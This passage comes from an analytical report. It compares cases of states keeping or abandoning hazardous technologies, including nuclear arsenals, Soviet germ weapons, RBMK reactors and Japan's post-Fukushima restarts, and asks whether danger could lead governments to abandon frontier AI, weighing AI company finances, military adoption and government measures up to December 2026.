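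The technical investigation stayed secret for half a century. The National Security Archive, a research group that gets government documents declassified, included it in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Both bombs were in the "safe" position, but the break-up of the aircraft pulled out safety pins that a crew would normally have removed, and the arming sequence began. Only a switch still set to "safe" prevented the first bomb from exploding. The impact with the ground turned the second bomb's switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts inside it. That bomb's high-voltage battery had never started because its parachute had not opened.

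A safety supervisor at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, later concluded that one "low voltage switch stood between the United States and a major catastrophe", in a document quoted by the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013). The switch did what its designers intended, but the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents, and the second bomb showed that a crash could turn it.

The other near-accident involved the warning system. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. A technician had put a training tape into a live computer. Officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow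 were fairly calm, and radar detected no missiles, according to the group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. After three more incidents in May and June 1980, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, called the situation "very serious" (National Security Archive). He nevertheless advised President Carter to expect another false alarm and rely on "human safeguards", according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

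The government responded to both kinds of danger with fixes. New procedures kept training tapes off the main warning computer. A review in the late 1960s limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million a year for the whole arsenal. The Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered plutonium. In the mid-1970s, however, Sandia's experts found that they could not calculate how unsafe some weapons would be in an accident. Senior officials decided to improve the weapons gradually rather than replace the whole stockpile, since no bomb had yet gone off by accident.

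A 1959 Sandia study had already explained that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" because the armed forces wanted weapons they could use at once. The study also warned that an accidental explosion might provoke a public reaction that led to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". Sandia's experts evidently thought that a real explosion could force cutbacks that near-accidents did not. They may have been right, but the secrecy around Goldsboro meant that public opinion was not tested.

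The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the number at 12,187 in January 2026. Most of the decline came with the end of the Cold War, not after an accident, and the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

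States have continued these programmes despite their cost and technical failures. America's next land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original budget, and the government chose it although cheaper alternatives seemed workable. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches. Project Pluto, by contrast, was cancelled even though it met nearly all its targets. Governments keep paying for nuclear weapons because they believe the weapons deter attack, and disarming unilaterally would leave their rivals' missiles in place.

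### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded the programme it had promised to end. Its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that made vaccines and medicines as cover for weapons work. By the late 1980s the whole programme may have employed 60,000 people, though that figure relies heavily on defectors' accounts. Former officials say it produced weapons from smallpox and plague, which, unlike the agents in Nixon's arsenal, spread from person to person.

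On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson led a team there in the early 1990s and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

The Soviet Union kept making anthrax after the 1979 leak at Sverdlovsk, but it moved the work to a new factory at Stepnogorsk, in a thinly populated part of Kazakhstan. Ken Alibek, who ran the factory and later defected, said it could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in about seven months of wartime production.

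The usefulness of germ weapons does not easily explain why the Soviet Union kept them. Alibek described plans to use them against cities in a total war, but in such a war nuclear weapons would already have done most of the damage. Kissinger had raised the same objection to the American programme in 1969. Suspicion of the Americans was one motive, and biologists had discovered that the armed forces would pay for research in molecular biology if it promised new weapons. Perhaps the most important difference from the United States was that nobody outside the Soviet programme could object to it. Nixon had faced critics in Congress, the press and the universities, whereas few Soviet citizens knew that their country had germ weapons.

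The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed. A defector told the British about it in 1989, Britain and the United States put pressure on Moscow, and Yeltsin banned offensive work in April 1992. The American government says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Chernobyl-type reactors

The RBMK, the Soviet reactor design that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, uses graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. If it turns to steam, the graphite keeps the chain reaction going with more neutrons available, so the power rises and boils more water. At Chernobyl, the shutdown rods at first raised the power further because their graphite ends pushed water out of the bottom of the core. The power reached about 100 times the reactor's rated level, according to *RBMK Reactors* by the World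 Nuclear Association, an industry body.

The designers' documents had stated that a loss of water would reduce the chain reaction, but according to the UN nuclear agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), a complete loss could increase it by four to five times the amount at which a reactor runs away too fast for anyone to control. Soviet engineers fitted 80 to 90 fixed neutron absorbers in the core of each surviving RBMK, which reduced the possible increase to about that amount, and used richer fuel to make up for the absorbed neutrons. They also redesigned the control rods, cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added a separate set of 24 emergency rods that can suppress the reaction in under 2.5 seconds. They could not easily add a Western-style containment building, and the RBMKs still lack one.

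The three undamaged reactors at Chernobyl went back into service after the accident, and the last of them closed only in 2000. The Soviet Union also started two new RBMKs, in 1987 and 1990. Kraev (2026), in *Russia Extends Leningrad-4 Nuclear Plant Operating Licence For Five Years*, counts seven still running, all in Russia. The extension would let Leningrad-4 operate until it is almost 50 years old, and Russia is building newer reactors beside it as replacements. The remaining RBMKs are being retired because of their age, and the World Nuclear Association, in *Russia* (2026), expects them to close by the mid-2030s, about half a century after the accident.

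Lithuania did give up its RBMKs, two large reactors it had inherited at Ignalina. They supplied about 70 per cent of its electricity at very low cost, but the European Union regarded the design as unsafe and made closure a condition of membership. When the government agreed to close the plant, the American state broadcaster VOA reported that Ignalina had been the main obstacle to Lithuania's entry. The first reactor stopped at the end of 2004 and the second at the end of 2009, although the owners had expected to run them until 2014 and 2017.

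In a 2008 referendum, most of those who voted supported running Ignalina's second reactor for longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count, according to the environmental group Bellona (2008). After the closure, electricity prices rose sharply and Lithuania had to import much of its power, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Lithuania* (2026). The association also maintains that modifications had made a Chernobyl-style explosion impossible at the plant. If so, Lithuania gave up a great deal to remove a danger that was smaller than the EU believed.

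Hazard was the deciding reason for the closure (high confidence), since the EU would have had no reason to demand it if the reactors had been harmless. But the fear was mainly among other governments, and the EU persuaded Lithuania to close the reactors by offering something it wanted more. The EU also promised compensation, and its members are paying about 95 per cent of a decommissioning bill of more than €2.5 billion. Relative to the size of the country, giving up Ignalina was a larger sacrifice for Lithuania than giving up nuclear power was for Germany, although Lithuania received much more in return.

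### Japan after Fukushima

Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity, when the tsunami hit Fukushima in March 2011. Operators shut down the remaining reactors one by one for inspections, and by May 2012 none was running. Two then restarted and operated for a little over a year. After they stopped in September 2013, Japan had no nuclear electricity until a reactor restarted in August 2015.

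Japan's old nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. Investigators criticised Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, for a poor safety culture and for collusion with the safety authorities (The Independent's *World's largest nuclear plant restarts for first time since Fukushima meltdown*). In 2012 the government replaced the regulator with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose standards came into force in 2013. To meet them, TEPCO built a seawall 15 metres above sea level at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and added several backup power supplies and equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions (The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026)). Two reactors there passed their safety review, but the authority then barred TEPCO from running them from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures.

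One of the two reactors restarted in January 2026. It was the fifteenth of Japan's 33 operable reactors to restart, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s TEPCO restarts world’s biggest nuclear plant* (2026). The industry association JAIF puts the combined capacity of the fifteen at 14.6 gigawatts, less than half that of all 33.

The accident led to the permanent closure of 21 reactors, ten of them at the two Fukushima plants. Most of the other eleven closed because their owners decided that bringing old units up to the new standards was not worth the cost, so here too the hazard led to closure by raising costs.

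Japan came close to abandoning nuclear power. In September 2012 its government aimed to phase it out by the end of the 2030s, but it lost an election three months later, and the next government dropped the plan. The energy policy of February 2025 omits the earlier language about reducing dependence on reactors. Its target is to generate 20 per cent of electricity from nuclear power by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10 per cent (The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026)). In July 2026 ministers announced that they would replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.

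Japan had more reason than Germany to fear its reactors, so perceived danger alone cannot explain why it kept them. It has very little fuel and no power cables to other countries. While the reactors stood idle, it generated electricity from imported gas and coal, so doing without nuclear power was possible but expensive. TEPCO's customers still pay at least 10 per cent more than those of two companies that have restarted more reactors. Japan also had no anti-nuclear party strong enough to threaten the government's majority, as the Greens did in Germany.

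Safety concerns can still stop individual plants. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. That September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there, and its president and chairman resigned, according to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

### Limits short of abandonment

Governments have often given up a dangerous way of using a technology while keeping most of the benefit. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Radioactive strontium from the tests had turned up in milk and children's teeth, and people in many countries were protesting. The governments also hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other states.

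The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons after they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The United States conducted about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, all of them underground, and Kennedy had promised his military chiefs an active underground programme in return for their support. Designers could learn most of what they needed from underground tests. A ban on all tests would have restricted the weapons programmes much more, but the negotiators failed to agree on one, officially because of a dispute over inspections. The limited treaty still reduced fallout sharply, even though France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

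Scientists themselves proposed the pause on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. Berg's group worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses or genes for antibiotic resistance might escape and infect people. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. These included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The scientists still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments.

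The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, turned these recommendations into rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as fears receded. Researchers lost some months of work on a limited set of experiments, and by 1978 they had bacteria making human insulin. The pause caused little loss partly because hardly anyone was yet making money from the technique. It also did not stop the Soviet Union from using genetic engineering in its weapons programme.

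In October 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, deadlier or easier to catch. Earlier that year, staff at federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a dangerous strain of flu, and had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new review process allowed the government to approve such experiments one at a time. Most research on these viruses, including work on vaccines, continued throughout.

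President Trump tightened the policy in May 2025. He ended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight, and suspended it in the United States until his science office wrote new rules. The office missed its 120-day deadline. Both pauses worked by withholding federal money, which has little direct effect on privately funded laboratories.

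### Kept and cancelled programmes compared

The table sorts the main programmes by how dangerous they were and by how useful they seemed to their sponsors when the decision was made. It includes weather satellites, a harmless technology that governments value, for contrast.

| | Useful at the time | Of little use at the time |
|---|---|---|
| High hazard | Kept: nuclear arsenals; Russia's RBMKs; Japan's reactors; the BN-600 breeder; Burevestnik; the Space Shuttle after Challenger. Abandoned: German, Italian and Lithuanian reactors; German passenger airships | Kept: Soviet biological weapons. Abandoned: the nuclear aircraft; Pluto; American biological weapons; South Africa's bombs; British airships; the Clinch River, Kalkar, Superphénix and Monju breeders |
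| Low hazard | Kept: weather satellites. Abandoned: OGAS, the Soviet computer network | Abandoned: French hovertrains; DARPA's thinking machines |

States abandoned four of the ten dangerous technologies that were useful and nine of the ten that were not useful. This fits the view that danger rarely ends a programme its sponsor badly wants. However, hazard was the deciding reason states abandoned each of the four useful technologies.

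These proportions do not estimate how often governments give up technologies, because the sample is small and hand-picked, and the kept technologies were included because they are famous for being both dangerous and still in use. The counting is also arbitrary. The arsenals of nine states appear as one entry, and counting each state separately would lower the abandoned share of the useful technologies from 40 per cent to 22. The lower row is nearly empty, so the table cannot show whether dangerous programmes end more often than harmless ones.

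Maas warned that hindsight makes abandoned technologies look unviable. It can also make surviving ones look necessary. The Soviet germ weapons are in the right-hand column because it is hard to see what they added to a nuclear arsenal. Someone could argue that Moscow must have valued them, since it spent so much on them, and move them to the left-hand column. That would remove the right-hand column's only exception, but only by treating the programme's survival as proof that it was useful.

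The best protection against this mistake is evidence from before the decision. That evidence is good for the American germ weapons, because White House reviewers doubted their usefulness before Nixon made his decision. It is weaker for the breeders, since some officials in every sponsoring country still wanted them. If all four breeders were counted as useful, states would have abandoned eight of 14 useful technologies (57 per cent) and five of the six others (83 per cent). The useful technologies would still have been abandoned less often, but the difference would be about half as large.

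## Whether frontier AI is too useful and profitable to abandon

Sceptics can turn the history of cancelled programmes into an argument that danger will not stop frontier AI:

1. States have mostly abandoned technologies that cost too much or had little use.
2. Frontier AI is useful and worth what it costs.
3. Hazard alone will therefore not make states abandon it.

Most of the cancelled programmes fit the first premise, but Germany, Italy and Lithuania gave up useful reactors because of the hazard. Even if both premises are true, they show only that abandonment is unlikely.

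The second premise can be true for a state and false for the companies, because a state may value the technology for reasons other than profit, such as military strength or economic growth. Nuclear arsenals have never made a profit, and Concorde flew until 2003 although Britain and France never recovered the cost of developing it. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so the state's own remaining cost, C in the decision rule, is small. The companies' losses count toward C only if taxpayers have to cover them.

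### Revenue and losses

In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first frontier AI company to list on a stock market, which required it to publish its accounts. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. But $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that Anthropic had issued, which could be converted into shares, had risen in value. The operating loss excludes this charge, so it is a better guide to the business. *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express, 2026) gives the third-quarter figures from an amended prospectus, and *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives the 2025 figures from a draft that Reuters saw.

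OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still a private company. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* attributes the company's 2025 figures to documents obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarises press reports, based partly on an unnamed source, of what OpenAI told investors about its third quarter.

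| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | More than $8 billion | Draft prospectus |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | Prospectus; interim figures, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | Amended prospectus; normally unaudited |
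| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | Leaked documents |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | About $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Press reports of an investor presentation; unaudited |

Customers clearly want these models, but it is less clear that selling them is profitable. Anthropic came close to breaking even in 2026, while OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's finances expect it to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI reportedly expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. These forecasts need caution because in October the company put its current revenue at about $50 billion a year, roughly $20 billion less than investors had heard a month earlier, according to *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара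 за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026) from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg.

Investors still wanted Anthropic's shares. The company sold them at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Including a private share sale, the company raised more than $107 billion, a record. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts its market value that evening at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue.

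These prices are quite uncertain. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, but by early November, after technology shares fell sharply, many were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that the investment firm Truist looked at 32 of the biggest listings ever and found that more than half fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year.

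Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) adds that the company cannot cancel a large part of these contracts and that $70 billion falls due within twelve months. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it will not run out soon. But it has to keep growing fast, and its quarterly growth has already slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent.

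There is also some doubt about how much customers gain. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) cites an IBM survey in which AI had paid off in only about a quarter of cases, and other research in which only 16 per cent of AI projects had spread across a whole company. Jacobs reports that some businesses are resisting OpenAI's prices and asking for clearer returns. But Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from experimentation or fear of falling behind, but companies rarely increase their spending that much on a tool they find useless.

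Revenue can also overstate frontier AI's value to society. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules.

### What governments use it for

The US Defense Department went from about 80,000 AI users to 1.5 million in a year, according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it was using AI for office work and intelligence but concentrating on combat systems. In September, more than 2 million people used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). That is about two-thirds of the department's military and civilian staff. Roughly half a million were "power users", according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half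 a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

These numbers measure use, and the department's leaders were pressing everyone to adopt the tools. The numbers do not show that AI helps to win battles. Still, two million people already use AI for something, whereas the nuclear aircraft's supporters could only forecast its usefulness, and the Joint Chiefs could not name a weapon that needed its engine.

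Officials have also compared the danger of AI with the danger of going without it. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) told the leaders of its priority projects to put a first version in users' hands within six months. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy*, a critical article, quotes the memorandum's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. War Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department would treat barriers such as testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In the terms of the decision rule, officials were stating that B is larger than wH, although nobody published an estimate of either.

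American officials say that giving up frontier AI would mainly weaken their position against rivals. Graham reports that when people called for a slowdown in 2026, the department's chief AI officer replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued that falling behind technologically was the greatest danger. The opposing team accepted that the country had to develop AI quickly, but doubted that racing would make it safer. These arguments count against the United States stopping alone. If China stopped too, much of the military loss would disappear, as it did for the three governments that gave up atmospheric nuclear tests together.

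Civil governments mostly discuss AI's value in terms of productivity. In January 2025 the British government, citing the International Monetary Fund, said that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the country over a decade. In a government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants using Microsoft's Copilot reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own staff's use and found no robust evidence that they had become more productive. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at eleven federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their models for $1, so wide use after that date is weak evidence of what agencies would pay.

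Civil governments could give up today's AI with little immediate loss to their own offices. The larger loss would be the growth they expect it to bring to the wider economy, which is still mostly a forecast.

### What a financial collapse would end

Individual companies have paused some work over safety, but a market collapse could cut funding for training new models across much of the industry at once. OpenAI would be in financial trouble first, because it spends far more than it earns and depends on new investors. Anthropic could operate on its cash reserves for a while. Google and Microsoft could pay for AI with profits from their other businesses if their shareholders let them, and the Chinese government would have its own reasons to continue.

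A collapse would destroy much more of the companies' value than of their technology. A trained model is a set of files that costs almost nothing to store, and anyone can keep using the open models already released. The data centres would still stand, and new owners could buy them cheaply. Similarly, British railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the network more than doubled in length over the same years because the companies finished lines they had already begun.

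AI chips become outdated within a few years, while railway track lasts for decades, so a long slump could set back the largest training runs more than the railway comparison suggests. This would probably still be a pause and not abandonment, because investors would return when prices recovered or computing became cheaper. DARPA gave up on thinking machines in the early 1990s after disappointing results, and private companies later took up the goal again with much more money.

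In a slump, companies would also cut spending without regard to danger. A company short of cash might cancel a risky training run, but it might just as easily dismiss its safety researchers. Governments might also rescue AI companies. The United States took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, so it might well rescue an AI company that its armed forces relied on.

A collapse could make the most difference by lowering the level of danger needed to justify a ban. If investors and officials came to believe that better models would bring little extra benefit, a moderate danger might be enough, as it was when the United States gave up its germ weapons.

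### Withholding money and forbidding others to spend it

Congress stopped funding the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1983 after its supporters failed to win a vote for more money. It did not have to ban breeder reactors. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, would carry on with their investors' money if the government did nothing. Opponents would need a majority to pass a prohibition, and in the US Senate they would normally need 60 of 100 votes to bring it to a final vote. The coalition that stopped Clinch River had 56 votes, so one of the same size would fail.

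A prohibition would also impose losses on people who had no stake in the old defence programmes. The research firm Intropic estimates that by the end of 2026 index funds, which buy shares automatically on behalf of savers, will take up to 30 per cent of the shares Anthropic offered, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which sell the chips and computing that AI companies need, bought shares in the private sale. Few voters ever used a breeder reactor or a germ weapon, but OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion.

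Germany's nuclear phase-out is the closest precedent, because private companies owned most of the reactors and the state had to forbid their use. It paid four of the companies €2.43 billion in compensation. Anthropic alone was worth several hundred times that on the day it went public. Courts might not award owners the full value of their shares, and the German companies did not get full value, but the prospect of such claims would make legislators hesitate.

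Private ownership makes stopping easier in other ways. Ministers would not have to admit to wasting public money, as they do when they cancel their own programme. A ban would cost the government little to carry out, though it would reduce tax revenue. A government can also withhold contracts, permits for data centres or licences to export chips.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy, is built by private developers and is hard to detect because it is digital. Several of the works propose controls on advanced chips to address the detection problem, much as states control the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs. Such controls would help a government enforce a ban on very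 large training runs but would do little about models that people have already copied.

### What exactly a state would give up

Few people who worry about frontier AI ask for every model in use to be switched off. A government could instead ban companies from training models more capable than today's, or ban only the use of AI to design and build its own successors. These choices would cost very different amounts. The next best option to a more capable model is the model people already have, so B is only the added benefit of the new one.

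The invented industrial technology described earlier had a benefit of 500, a cost of 100 and a possible catastrophe with a harm of 5,000. The government gave harm a weight of 0.75, so the catastrophe counted as 3,750. With a net benefit of 400, the government would stop only if it estimated the chance of catastrophe at more than 400 / 3,750, or about 11 per cent. Suppose that existing models provide 400 of the benefit for 40 of the cost, and that only the next generation could cause the catastrophe. The next generation then adds a benefit of 100 for a cost of 60. Its net benefit is 40, so the government would stop at a chance above 40 / 3,750, or about 1 per cent.

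OpenAI's accounts suggest that research is responsible for most of its losses. Jacobs reports that the company spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue, but only $7.5 billion on the direct costs of its service. Without the research it would have lost about $1.7 billion instead of $20.9 billion. A company that stopped research while others continued would soon lose customers to rivals with better models. If every company had to stop training larger models, that threat would mostly disappear, and some might become profitable sooner.

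Shareholders would still lose heavily. At the close of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect better models to bring in much more revenue. The computing contracts would also be a burden, although the company could use some of the capacity to serve customers.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic describes AI that improves AI as the core of its business in its prospectus and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz concludes that the company will slow development only if the whole industry does. He reads the prospectus as someone very worried about the dangers of AI. But if his description is correct, much of the loss Anthropic fears comes from competition, and a rule that bound all AI developers would remove that part.

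Such a rule would be hard to write. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and customers buy Claude for the same purpose. The government would have to forbid a particular use of a product that remained on sale, and then inspect the companies for compliance.

Existing models are not a perfect substitute for new ones. They carry hazards of their own, and developers can make them more capable without a new training run by giving them better tools or more time to work on a problem. A military will be satisfied with existing models only if it expects its rivals to stop developing new ones. France, by contrast, could close its Superphénix breeder reactor and still get its electricity from ordinary reactors, whatever other countries did with their breeders.

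The second premise therefore holds for current models, which have more than a billion users and are widely used by the American armed forces. It is much weaker for the next generation. Developing better models accounts for most of OpenAI's known losses, and the benefits of those models are still forecasts, so the value of today's AI does not show that a government would lose as much by forbidding its successors.

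### Why organisations drop individual AI systems

Organisations often abandon particular AI systems, and Chappidi and Singh studied their reasons. They first reviewed academic papers, journalism and reports by industry and campaign groups, and sorted the reasons they found into six categories:

- ethical concerns, such as discrimination or invasion of privacy
- feedback from people with an interest in the system, including protests by users and staff
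- problems in development, such as poor data or a model that performs badly
- organisational dynamics, such as changed priorities or a lack of support from managers
- shortages of money, computing power, time or expertise
- legal and regulatory concerns

They then searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases of abandonment between 2016 and 2025. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of them, and shortages of resources in only four. They also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned systems and five more that the respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. Ethical concerns contributed to only three of these 17 cases, shortages of resources to nine and problems in development to 14.

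The two sources differ mainly because of how cases got into them. People report systems to the incident database for causing harm or controversy, and 85 per cent of the abandoned ones had already gone into use. The survey included failures that never reached the public. It was small and relied on volunteers, so its proportions are only suggestive. But someone who looked only at the database would conclude that ethics decides nearly everything, just as a list of cancelled dangerous programmes exaggerates the influence of danger.

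Official explanations for withdrawing AI systems were no more reliable than those for ending the older programmes. According to Chappidi and Singh, critics objected that Alpaca, a language model built at Stanford University, spread misinformation, but when the university withdrew it, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would be weak evidence about whether states will abandon frontier AI. Companies or public agencies made most of these decisions, each about one product, with little at stake for national security. Many systems were later brought back into use. Chappidi and Singh had to exclude cases in which an organisation had merely changed a system or moved it elsewhere. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to run them in Pittsburgh.

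An organisation that abandons one AI system often replaces it with another. OpenAI shut down its video model, Sora, in 2026 and concentrated on products for programmers and businesses. One organisation in the survey gave up building its own language model, partly because buying one was cheaper or easier. The study counts that as an abandoned AI system, although the organisation probably became a customer of one of the companies that build the largest models.

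## Whether danger could stop a technology that pays

By early December 2026, no government had abandoned frontier AI. Several had begun to limit it, and the American government was both limiting and promoting it.

### What governments had done by December 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners before offering it more widely. The government would approve each customer, but it did not ask OpenAI to stop developing the model. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the national cyber director's office and the White House science office, so the main worry was probably cyberattacks.

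The European Commission gained powers on 2 August to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask a company to restrict the model or take it off the market. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. However, these powers apply to one model at a time.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised internal controls on their models, teams to run the controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams (iDNES.cz, 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. At the same event he backed building more data centres (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more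 data centers*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force's members commissioned a study of the risks and planned a system for companies to report incidents, but did not discuss new laws or rules. Trump had said the force would keep America in the lead.

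CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the signatories agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have its board committee meet by then.

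California may go further. In November, a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting state officials shut down a model immediately if it threatened an imminent catastrophe. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, and officials would have to lift it once the danger had passed (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The panel also wanted the government to be able to limit the use of AI to design AI (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). None of this was law yet. On 23 November, Newsom asked legislators to pass his proposals before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, 2026).

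A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Systems that their operators offer to others must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so it could have paid the fine and kept operating.

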